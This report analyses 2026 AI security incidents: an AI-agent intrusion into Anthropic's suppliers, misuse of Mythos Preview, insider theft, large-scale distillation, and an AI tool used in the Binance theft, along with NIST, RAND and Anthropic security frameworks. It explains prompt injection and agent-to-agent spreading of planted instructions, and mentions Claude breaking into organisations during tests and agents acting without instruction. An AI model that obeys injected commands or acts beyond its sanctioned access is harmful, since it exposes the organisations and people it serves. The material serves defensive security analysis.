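In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached salary details, job offers,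 meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It says Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

It also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both companies could be right about the timing if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked.

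Anthropic and Cathedral disagree more sharply about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral did its testing under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws in Anthropic's systems and report them. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible and followed accepted research practice. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws.

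Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells security and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. But they agree that the agents got in through suppliers' software, and Cathedral has not claimed to have reached the model weights. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind. That concern is reasonable for the business systems but weaker for the weights, although internal messages could help a more patient attacker work out whom to target next.

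### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that a group on the chat service Discord got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and kept that access for weeks. Tom's Hardware traces the access to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and traces that breach to one at another software supplier, LiteLLM.

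The group could use the model, but the reports do not suggest that it had a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) concluded that China must also have gained access, but this is a guess. The incident shows that people who were not on Anthropic's list of approved users could use the model, even in its first weeks.

### Employees

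The best-established theft was by an employee. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China (Fortune, 2024). A federal court convicted him in January 2026. According to *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* (Underhill, 2026), he took thousands of confidential documents, including designs for the infrastructure and software behind Google's large AI systems. Such designs are not a trained model, but they could help a rival train its own.

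In a more recent case, which has not yet gone to trial, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that people in this room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI staff found the device about two days after it was installed.

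The room had no camera at that point. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added one, and that the FBI says it filmed the engineer checking the spot where the recorder had been. The criminal complaint contains no explanation of why he wanted the recordings. Prosecutors said in a later filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

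The charge against the engineer concerns intercepting conversations, and prosecutors have said more serious charges could follow. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyers declined to comment to ABC News.

Some of these accusations involve no foreign country. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) gives xAI's side of the dispute.

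Know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, compared with RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method.

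A lab can lock most of its staff out of the model weights without stopping their work, but restricting the spread of know-how would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have tried. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

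### How much the absence of a confirmed weight theft proves

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights from an AI company up to December 2025, and none of the later cases described here is one either. The closest precedents are the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND lists.

This is only modest reassurance. A thief working for a government would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company might not notice the theft or might choose not to announce it. Some of the organisations that Claude broke into during tests did not notice for months. A frontier lab should be more likely to notice, partly because the files are so large. But a company's statement that it has no sign of theft is only as reliable as its monitoring, which outsiders usually can't check.

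### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival learn from a model without breaking into the company that made it. The rival trains a "student" model to imitate the stronger model's answers. Labs commonly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic objects to companies doing it secretly, on an industrial scale, with someone else's model. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it accused seven Chinese companies of this and gave totals for five.

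| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so ranking the companies by total is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about 8% of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average over the three months.

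Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's responses, then trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. They mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning, which gives the model being trained the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies. Those customers did not know that their confidential material was going to Anthropic. One set of requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

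These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it also reports that traffic from different companies was mixed, with some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the student models learned.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to unauthorized distillation since early 2025 and that Google has published its own findings. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method, so its complaint is about the lack of permission, the fake accounts and the stolen payment cards.

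Distillation has probably helped the Chinese developers more than a little, although how much is harder to say. Anthropic's own experiments produced significant gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Distillation is unlikely to explain the developers' progress by itself, because a company still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own before it can make much use of answers from another company's model.

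Anthropic now bans groups of linked accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures all control access to the hosted model. Stronger protection for the weights would not have stopped any of the campaigns.

### What guarding the weights buys

Distillation therefore supports an argument against spending heavily on weight security. If rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, and open-weight models catch up within months, a lab may be spending that money to protect something that will soon lose most of its value.

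Guarding a model's weights delays those who want to copy it. A thief who has the weights and the computers to run them can use the whole model almost at once, while a company that distils it has to collect its answers, train on them and accept an imperfect copy. The delay may be only a few months for each model, but those months can matter. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026, they would have had it while Glasswing's members were still repairing the flaws it had found. A state that stole it would probably not have published it, so defenders might not have known that they had lost their head start.

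This argument holds well for a lab's newest model but weakens as that model ages. It will also weaken for all models if the lag keeps shrinking. A sensible standard would let labs relax the most expensive protections on a model once freely available models can do the same things.

A stolen copy comes without the developer's safeguards, which is another argument for protecting weights. Open-weight models also come without them, and Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. The loss of safeguards alone therefore does not explain why theft is worse than open release or distillation.

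A company that distils a hosted model gets only the answers the model's filters let through. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, which it thought were less protected. Someone who had stolen Fable's weights would not have faced those filters.

Even this advantage is partial. Anthropic found that distillation can move a model towards dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Zhipu's switch to other models suggests that strong filters at one lab help less if another lab's are weak, which is a reason to set a common minimum standard for filters.

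The case for guarding weights is strongest for models that a lab has not released. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so theft is one of the few ways to get its abilities without developing them independently. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are closed to the general public. The Discord group's access shows that outsiders can sometimes reach a restricted model, but they have far less opportunity to reach a purely internal one, such as the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

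Stolen weights would also make distillation easier. The thief could generate as much training data as their computers allowed, including the model's full reasoning, and no provider could cut off their access.

Some security spending protects more than the weights. Checks on suppliers would have addressed the weaknesses behind the Cathedral intrusion and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, and precautions against dishonest staff protect designs and conversations too. Other measures, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while a model runs, do little to protect know-how and nothing to prevent distillation. The objection is stronger against those measures, especially when the model is already on sale and open-weight rivals are about to match it.

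## The Binance theft and security rules for companies that deploy AI

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance does not train frontier models, but its staff use AI tools, and the thieves used one of those tools in the theft.

### How the theft happened

Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the campaign to June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. The attackers had promoted the fake version through an advertisement, according to a person familiar with the incident quoted in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance's security team caught the software, replaced the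 computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and move cryptocurrency.

In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a nonexistent company and met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software did not detect. The attackers hid the evidence of their activity.

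On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the transfers, and got Binance's own signing service to approve the first payments. They do not seem to have needed the private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments from a wallet. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, reported no evidence that any had leaked.

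Almost $400 million left in those first transactions, and an internal alert went off. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not block every way of moving funds out, and staff had to work out how to revoke the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). The two sums may overlap. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

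### What outsiders can confirm

Anyone can follow the stolen money because cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers. The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets as the thieves tried to hide where the funds came from.

The evidence that North Korea was responsible is also fairly strong. *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 30 October that leading cryptocurrency analysts had already blamed an elite North Korean unit. A day later, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible", without the usual qualifiers such as "likely" or "suspected" (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI and the Secret Service named a group they call TraderTraitor, and the FBI listed addresses that held the stolen funds so that exchanges could block them (Greig,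 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied any role and called the accusation absurd. The tracing of the money is probably better evidence than the fake interviews, which resemble earlier North Korean operations but use a method that has been public for years and that other criminals could copy.

What happened inside Binance is harder to check. The Security Alliance, a non-profit, estimates that the intruders had access about eight weeks before the theft, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026). That fits Binance's account of the fake interview. But the ledgers do not record what safeguards Binance had on its internet-connected wallets, and 채 (2026) reported in *바이낸스, 핫월렛 안전장치 질문에 침묵…경쟁 거래소는 콜드월렛 비율 공개했다* that the company did not answer questions about them.

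The only evidence that an AI tool played a role comes from Binance's own investigation. In its first statement, soon after the theft, the company did not mention AI and said it suspected a single engineer's laptop. Its later report listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. Neither Greig nor AsiaOne reports what the tool was for, what it had permission to do, or whether it was an agent that could act on its own.

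Binance has some reason to stress how elaborate the attack was, since a sophisticated attacker makes the company look less careless, but much less reason to invent a weakness in its own AI tools. Its claim of such a weakness is therefore credible, though thinly supported, and Binance has hired a security company to check its findings.

### The argument that the novelty was the victim's AI

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the new thing about the theft is "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did". In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, did not require a model.

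North Korean groups stole large sums in much the same way before capable agents existed, so a theft like this does not require AI. But the attackers may still have used it. Nobody has published evidence either way about whether they used models of their own to write the malware or prepare the interviews.

Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools, which is only partly true. Anthropic had reported the month before that extortion groups were using AI keys stolen from their victims to run attacks. Those attacks were mainly on other organisations, though, while the Binance attackers used an AI tool to get further into the company that owned it.

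AI also served as bait in the June download. The attackers only had to know that engineers were eager to install AI coding tools, and did not need to use or tamper with an AI model. A company whose staff try new tools every month gives attackers a steady supply of plausible bait.

Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so he has a financial interest in concern about fake interviews. His main advice, which does not depend on that product, is that people should never run unvetted code on a work computer and should instead use a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He claims this "removes the entire attack". It would probably have blocked the route used in September, but Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, so the attackers would surely have tried again.

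### What a deployer adds to its exposure

If a company's staff only ask a chatbot general questions, the added risk comes mostly from what they type into it. The risk grows once the AI can read the company's files, run programs or change records.

An agent needs credentials to do its work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* gives the example of an office assistant that makes calendar entries. Such an assistant needs access to somebody's calendar, and a more useful one will need email and documents too. Many companies let an agent use the permissions of the employee who started it. An intruder who takes over that employee's computer can then use the agent to find in minutes what a stranger to the company might take days to locate. The agent's actions also appear in the logs as normal work by an authorised tool.

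An attacker may not need the employee's computer. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page, an email or a code file and waits for an agent to read it. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. There is no sign that this happened at Binance, but the risk makes an agent's permissions more important, because anyone who can send the agent something to read has a chance of influencing it.

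Companies that use a hosted model also hold keys to it. Thieves can steal these keys and use the model at the companies' expense, as the extortion groups did. Deployers can reduce this risk by replacing keys often, setting spending limits and investigating unexplained charges. The model's provider can also watch for misuse, but it may not know what a customer's normal activity looks like.

An AI system usually relies on outside software libraries, connectors to other services and often someone else's model. A flaw or malicious change in any of them can affect every company that uses it. The Discord group reportedly got access to Mythos Preview through breaches at suppliers.

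When a company runs several agents together, one that accepts a malicious instruction can pass it on to the others, which may be more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than one in an email from an unknown sender. An attacker who takes over one agent could therefore do more than that agent's own permissions allow.

### NIST's control overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing guidance for many of these problems. It calls the documents overlays. Each one adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* sets out five subjects:

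- generative AI, such as a company assistant built on a language model
- predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, for instance in credit decisions
- single agents
- several agents working together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST's overlays are voluntary, and organisations can adopt only the suggestions they want. The agency published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began that October.

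In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay that covers only predictive AI. Its examples are a system that forecasts when machines will break down and one that screens job applicants. The agency planned to publish full drafts of the overlay and an introductory volume by the middle of 2026, followed by volumes on generative AI, developers and finally agents. It aimed to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

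The schedule seems to have slipped. When NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 20 October, the newest document listed was still the January outline. The project still covers the same systems, but the update changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

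Starting with predictive AI made some sense when NIST planned the project, since banks and employers had used such systems for years. But agents were involved in most of the serious AI incidents of 2026, and companies that deploy agents will wait longest for their overlay.

In its January outline, NIST takes its list of known attacks on AI systems and matches each attack to controls in the catalogue. It marks the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and writes advice on applying these and the additional controls to AI.

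NIST expects organisations to have already put in place its moderate baseline, the set of controls meant for systems whose failure would cause serious, but not catastrophic, harm. The overlay therefore doesn't have to repeat hundreds of pages of general advice, but a small firm that hasn't set up basic access controls or logging cannot make its new agent secure by following the overlay alone.

The moderate baseline may also be too low for some deployers. A tool that can help someone gain access to $6.3 billion probably belongs in the high-impact category. NIST asked for comments on the assumption of a moderate baseline and said it would revisit it.

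The outline covers 11 sample controls in detail. Five are already in the moderate baseline and six are extra, including one on preventing data from leaving the system and one on analysing likely threats during development. NIST kept the wording of all 11 requirements and mainly added explanations of what each one means for AI. For one control, it suggested when to scan for vulnerabilities, such as after a significant change to the model. It also listed nearly 50 other controls that it might include, such as output filtering and checks on where components come from.

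This is decent evidence that existing controls can cover much of what deployers need, at least for predictive AI. But NIST called its list incomplete and asked whether the catalogue lacks any controls that AI systems need.

The most useful sample for agents is on least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access they need. NIST explicitly applies this rule to AI agents. It suggests giving automated services their own unshared identities and limiting them to particular data and computers. A company that did this could see which actions were the agent's and shut the agent out without locking out the employee. But NIST only asks organisations to "consider" such identities, so an auditor would have little basis for failing a company that considered them and decided not to use them.

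NIST's advice on hidden commands needs more work before it suits language models. The outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as companies check for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by telling the database which text is a command and which is data. They have no equally dependable way to do that with a language model, which can follow an instruction phrased in any number of ordinary sentences. The overlays for generative AI and agents should therefore assume that some malicious instructions will get through, and focus on limiting what the agent can do next.

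### Guidance from security agencies and a bank regulator

On 16 October, less than two weeks before the theft, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that deployers can already use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with AI agents. It concerns the capable agents that companies use now, despite its title.

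The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but added that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Deployers can easily adopt several of them: training staff to respond, checking that monitoring works, keeping evidence, and confirming that a problem is contained before turning an agent back on. Other practices cover telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

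In their guidance, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. That definition covers the break-ins during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the Binance hijacking if the attackers directed the AI tool themselves. A deployer would want to take many of the same measures in either case. A version of the guidance for deployers should cover both, particularly because a company that sees its agent misbehaving may not know at first whether someone else is directing it.

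Companies have more reason to follow voluntary guidance when a supervisor asks about it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI. The framework from OCC (2026) covers human oversight, outside suppliers, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit, and includes an illustrative way to sort agents by risk. Banks that expect these examinations have a good reason to find out what their agents can do before an examiner asks, but most companies that deploy AI have no such examiner.

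### Applying the rules to Binance

The control that would have protected the AI tool depends on how the attackers used it. If the tool had broad permissions and they simply gave it instructions, least privilege is the most relevant control, because a tool confined to one engineer's work should not have been able to help anyone reach the wallet developers' computers.

But Greig reports that the attackers' access also let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. If they tampered with the AI tool and colleagues' computers then trusted it, tighter permissions might have helped less than checking that the software was authentic and unaltered. NIST's catalogue has controls for both measures, and the outline lists them as samples or candidates for the overlay.

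Monitoring could have helped in either case. Nine days passed between the hijacking and the theft, whereas AI agents have completed some attacks in hours. The defenders needed only an alert about unusual use of the tool and someone to investigate it within a week.

The other failures had little to do with AI.

| Event at Binance | Measure that bears on it | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer installed a fake AI coding tool | Let staff install software only from approved sources | No, although AI was the bait |
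| An engineer ran a job assignment that contained malware | Keep unvetted code off work computers | No |
| The attackers used an internal AI tool to reach two more computers | Limit the tool's permissions, check that nobody has altered it and monitor its use | Partly |
| The attackers started transfers with stolen credentials | Require separate approval for very large transfers | No |
| Staff had to work out how to revoke authorisations during the theft | Write and rehearse an emergency shutdown | No |

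The last row may describe the most expensive failure. In Greig's account, Binance received its first alert after almost $400 million of the eventual $6.34 billion had been transferred, so more than 90% of the money seems to have left after that warning. A rehearsed way to stop every kind of transfer could have saved billions, whatever the attackers had done with the AI tool. Separate approval for large transfers might have stopped them even earlier, but Binance has not said what approvals it required.

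Binance's 57 successes also suggest that a company should plan for an attacker who already controls an employee's computer, because a company that faces this many attempts will eventually miss one. Binance knew after June that the attackers had identified its wallet team, which was a good reason to put extra barriers around those few people.

Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting, perhaps on a company laptop, to report it. He does not claim that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report, which costs almost nothing and could give the security team days or weeks of extra warning.

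Binance says it has since closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected systems, tightened its controls on devices and wallets, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Those steps mostly address the ordinary failures. None of the US guidance requires Binance to explain what its AI tool could reach and how the attackers took it over, but that explanation would let other deployers check whether their own tools have the same weakness.

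## RAND's five security levels for model weights

A deployer such as Binance can take most of its rules from ordinary corporate security. A frontier lab also has to decide how much security would stop a foreign state from copying its best model. Most discussion of that question uses terms from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. By then, labs had begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but the policies did not yet include concrete plans. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that labs and governments would mean the same thing when they called a model well protected.

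### How RAND built the levels

RAND relied mainly on interviews. Of its 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so previously. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The group knew how labs operate and what government hackers can do, but many worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of Irregular, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular supplied the test environments in three of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, so he has a commercial interest in how labs approach security.

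RAND first collected ways to steal weights. It kept a route if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Outsiders can't check the few routes that rest only on experts' word. The 38 routes fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 routes)
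- misusing existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping (3)
- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover (7)
- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

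Fifteen of the 38 involve buildings, suppliers or people, so a lab with excellent network security could still lose its weights.

The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each route in a single operation against an average technology company. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND combined these into a rough average. The scores therefore summarize informed opinion and do not measure how often attacks succeed.

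RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack route it blocks, then revised the lists with the experts. Eight routes scored 1 for criminals and amateurs but higher for states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. Each security level should stop attackers in the class with the same number. The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduces RAND's definitions and extends its scale.

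| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time for one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
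| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

RAND's OC3 category includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defenses needed only partly overlap.

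Meeting a level does not guarantee complete protection. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, and the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If, for illustration, each attempt on a lab had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed would be about 64%. A lab at SL4 would therefore still need to detect failed attempts and fix any weaknesses they exposed.

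RAND measured attackers by people, time and money, and AI agents have since changed how much an attacker can do with each. Logan Graham estimated that one operator using Claude could do the work of ten people, which matches the difference in headcount between OC2 and OC3. AISI spent $168 on a typical run against its hardest simulated network, which is well within an amateur's budget. Neither figure shows that amateurs can now do what crime syndicates do, but a lab that settled on SL2 in 2024 should reconsider which attackers that level still stops.

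### The measures at each level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 consists largely of the protections a company gets by using modern products properly: multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security software and a cloud provider's data centres. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to add new flaws than to fix old ones.

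At SL2, the lab applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps weights only on servers, monitors every copy on its network, and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at this level.

SL3 adds protection against insiders. The lab sharply reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. Researchers work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. The lab also plants honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them. An intruder has to defeat two independent layers of security to reach the weights.

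SL4 no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how much data can leave the system. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, protects the weights in use. The lab bans personal devices near the weights, vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It also needs four independent layers of security. These measures start to interfere with daily work and were the most controversial among the experts.

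SL5 calls for eight independent layers and a network with no connection to the outside world, among other controls.

### What RAND thought feasible in 2024

RAND found that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. SL4 was harder, partly because confidential computing was not ready for production use. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step and thought it feasible in the near term.

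RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Customers use commercial models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Labs would need equipment that did not yet exist, and probably help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years. But RAND left out measures that depended on new research or might prove impossible, so it treated SL5 mainly as an engineering problem.

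The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. The lower levels are therefore a fairly firm guide to good practice, but the upper ones are a compromise between people who disagreed about the basics.

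### Limits on outgoing traffic, an illustration

Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows why RAND included limits on the data leaving a system.

A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

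Ordinary use of a language model needs much less capacity because text is compact. At about six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words every second, so a lab's researchers could question an internal model all day without noticing the limit. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit because an intruder who controlled the software could switch off a limit set there.

A popular public service is harder to protect. If it sends a million words a second, it needs about 48 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could copy the file in less than two days. Limiting each server separately does not solve the problem, because a thief who controlled 100 servers limited to 1 megabit per second each would need about 22 hours.

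RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different systems, because the limits suit a research model with a few hundred users much better than a product with millions.

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. RAND observes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Ninety-three days is plenty for a lab that investigates unusual traffic every day, but too short for an organisation like the one Claude broke into in January 2026, which did not know about the intrusion for at least six months.

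Traffic limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, or protect a second copy on a less secure system. They don't prevent distillation either, since it uses the ordinary answers that the limits are designed to let through. They offer almost no protection for research ideas, because a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would get through the slower connection in less than a tenth of a second.

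### What the labs have promised

Anthropic has changed its promises about weight security several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy also included a commitment to pause development.

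ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, and the two have much in common. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists the controls it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, including approval by several people for access to weights, permissions that expire, and decoys such as fake model weights.

But in May 2025 Anthropic loosened ASL-3. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. The change was more than the minor revision Anthropic called it, because stopping insiders is a main purpose of RAND's SL3, and the best-established theft from an AI company was by an employee. ASL-3 still covers less sophisticated insiders, who may well be more common.

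Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped work while careless ones carried on, the careless labs would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match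 it, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises only to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic has also promised outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances.

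Anthropic's point about competitors is a better reason for refusing to pause alone than for leaving SL4 optional. Strong security protects a lab's model whatever its rivals do. That protection is worth less if a rival has a similar model and weaker security, because a thief can steal the rival's model instead. But when a lab is ahead, no rival has an equivalent model to steal.

Anthropic also publishes security goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the July deadline could fall months after its models reach the point where it recommends SL4 for the industry.

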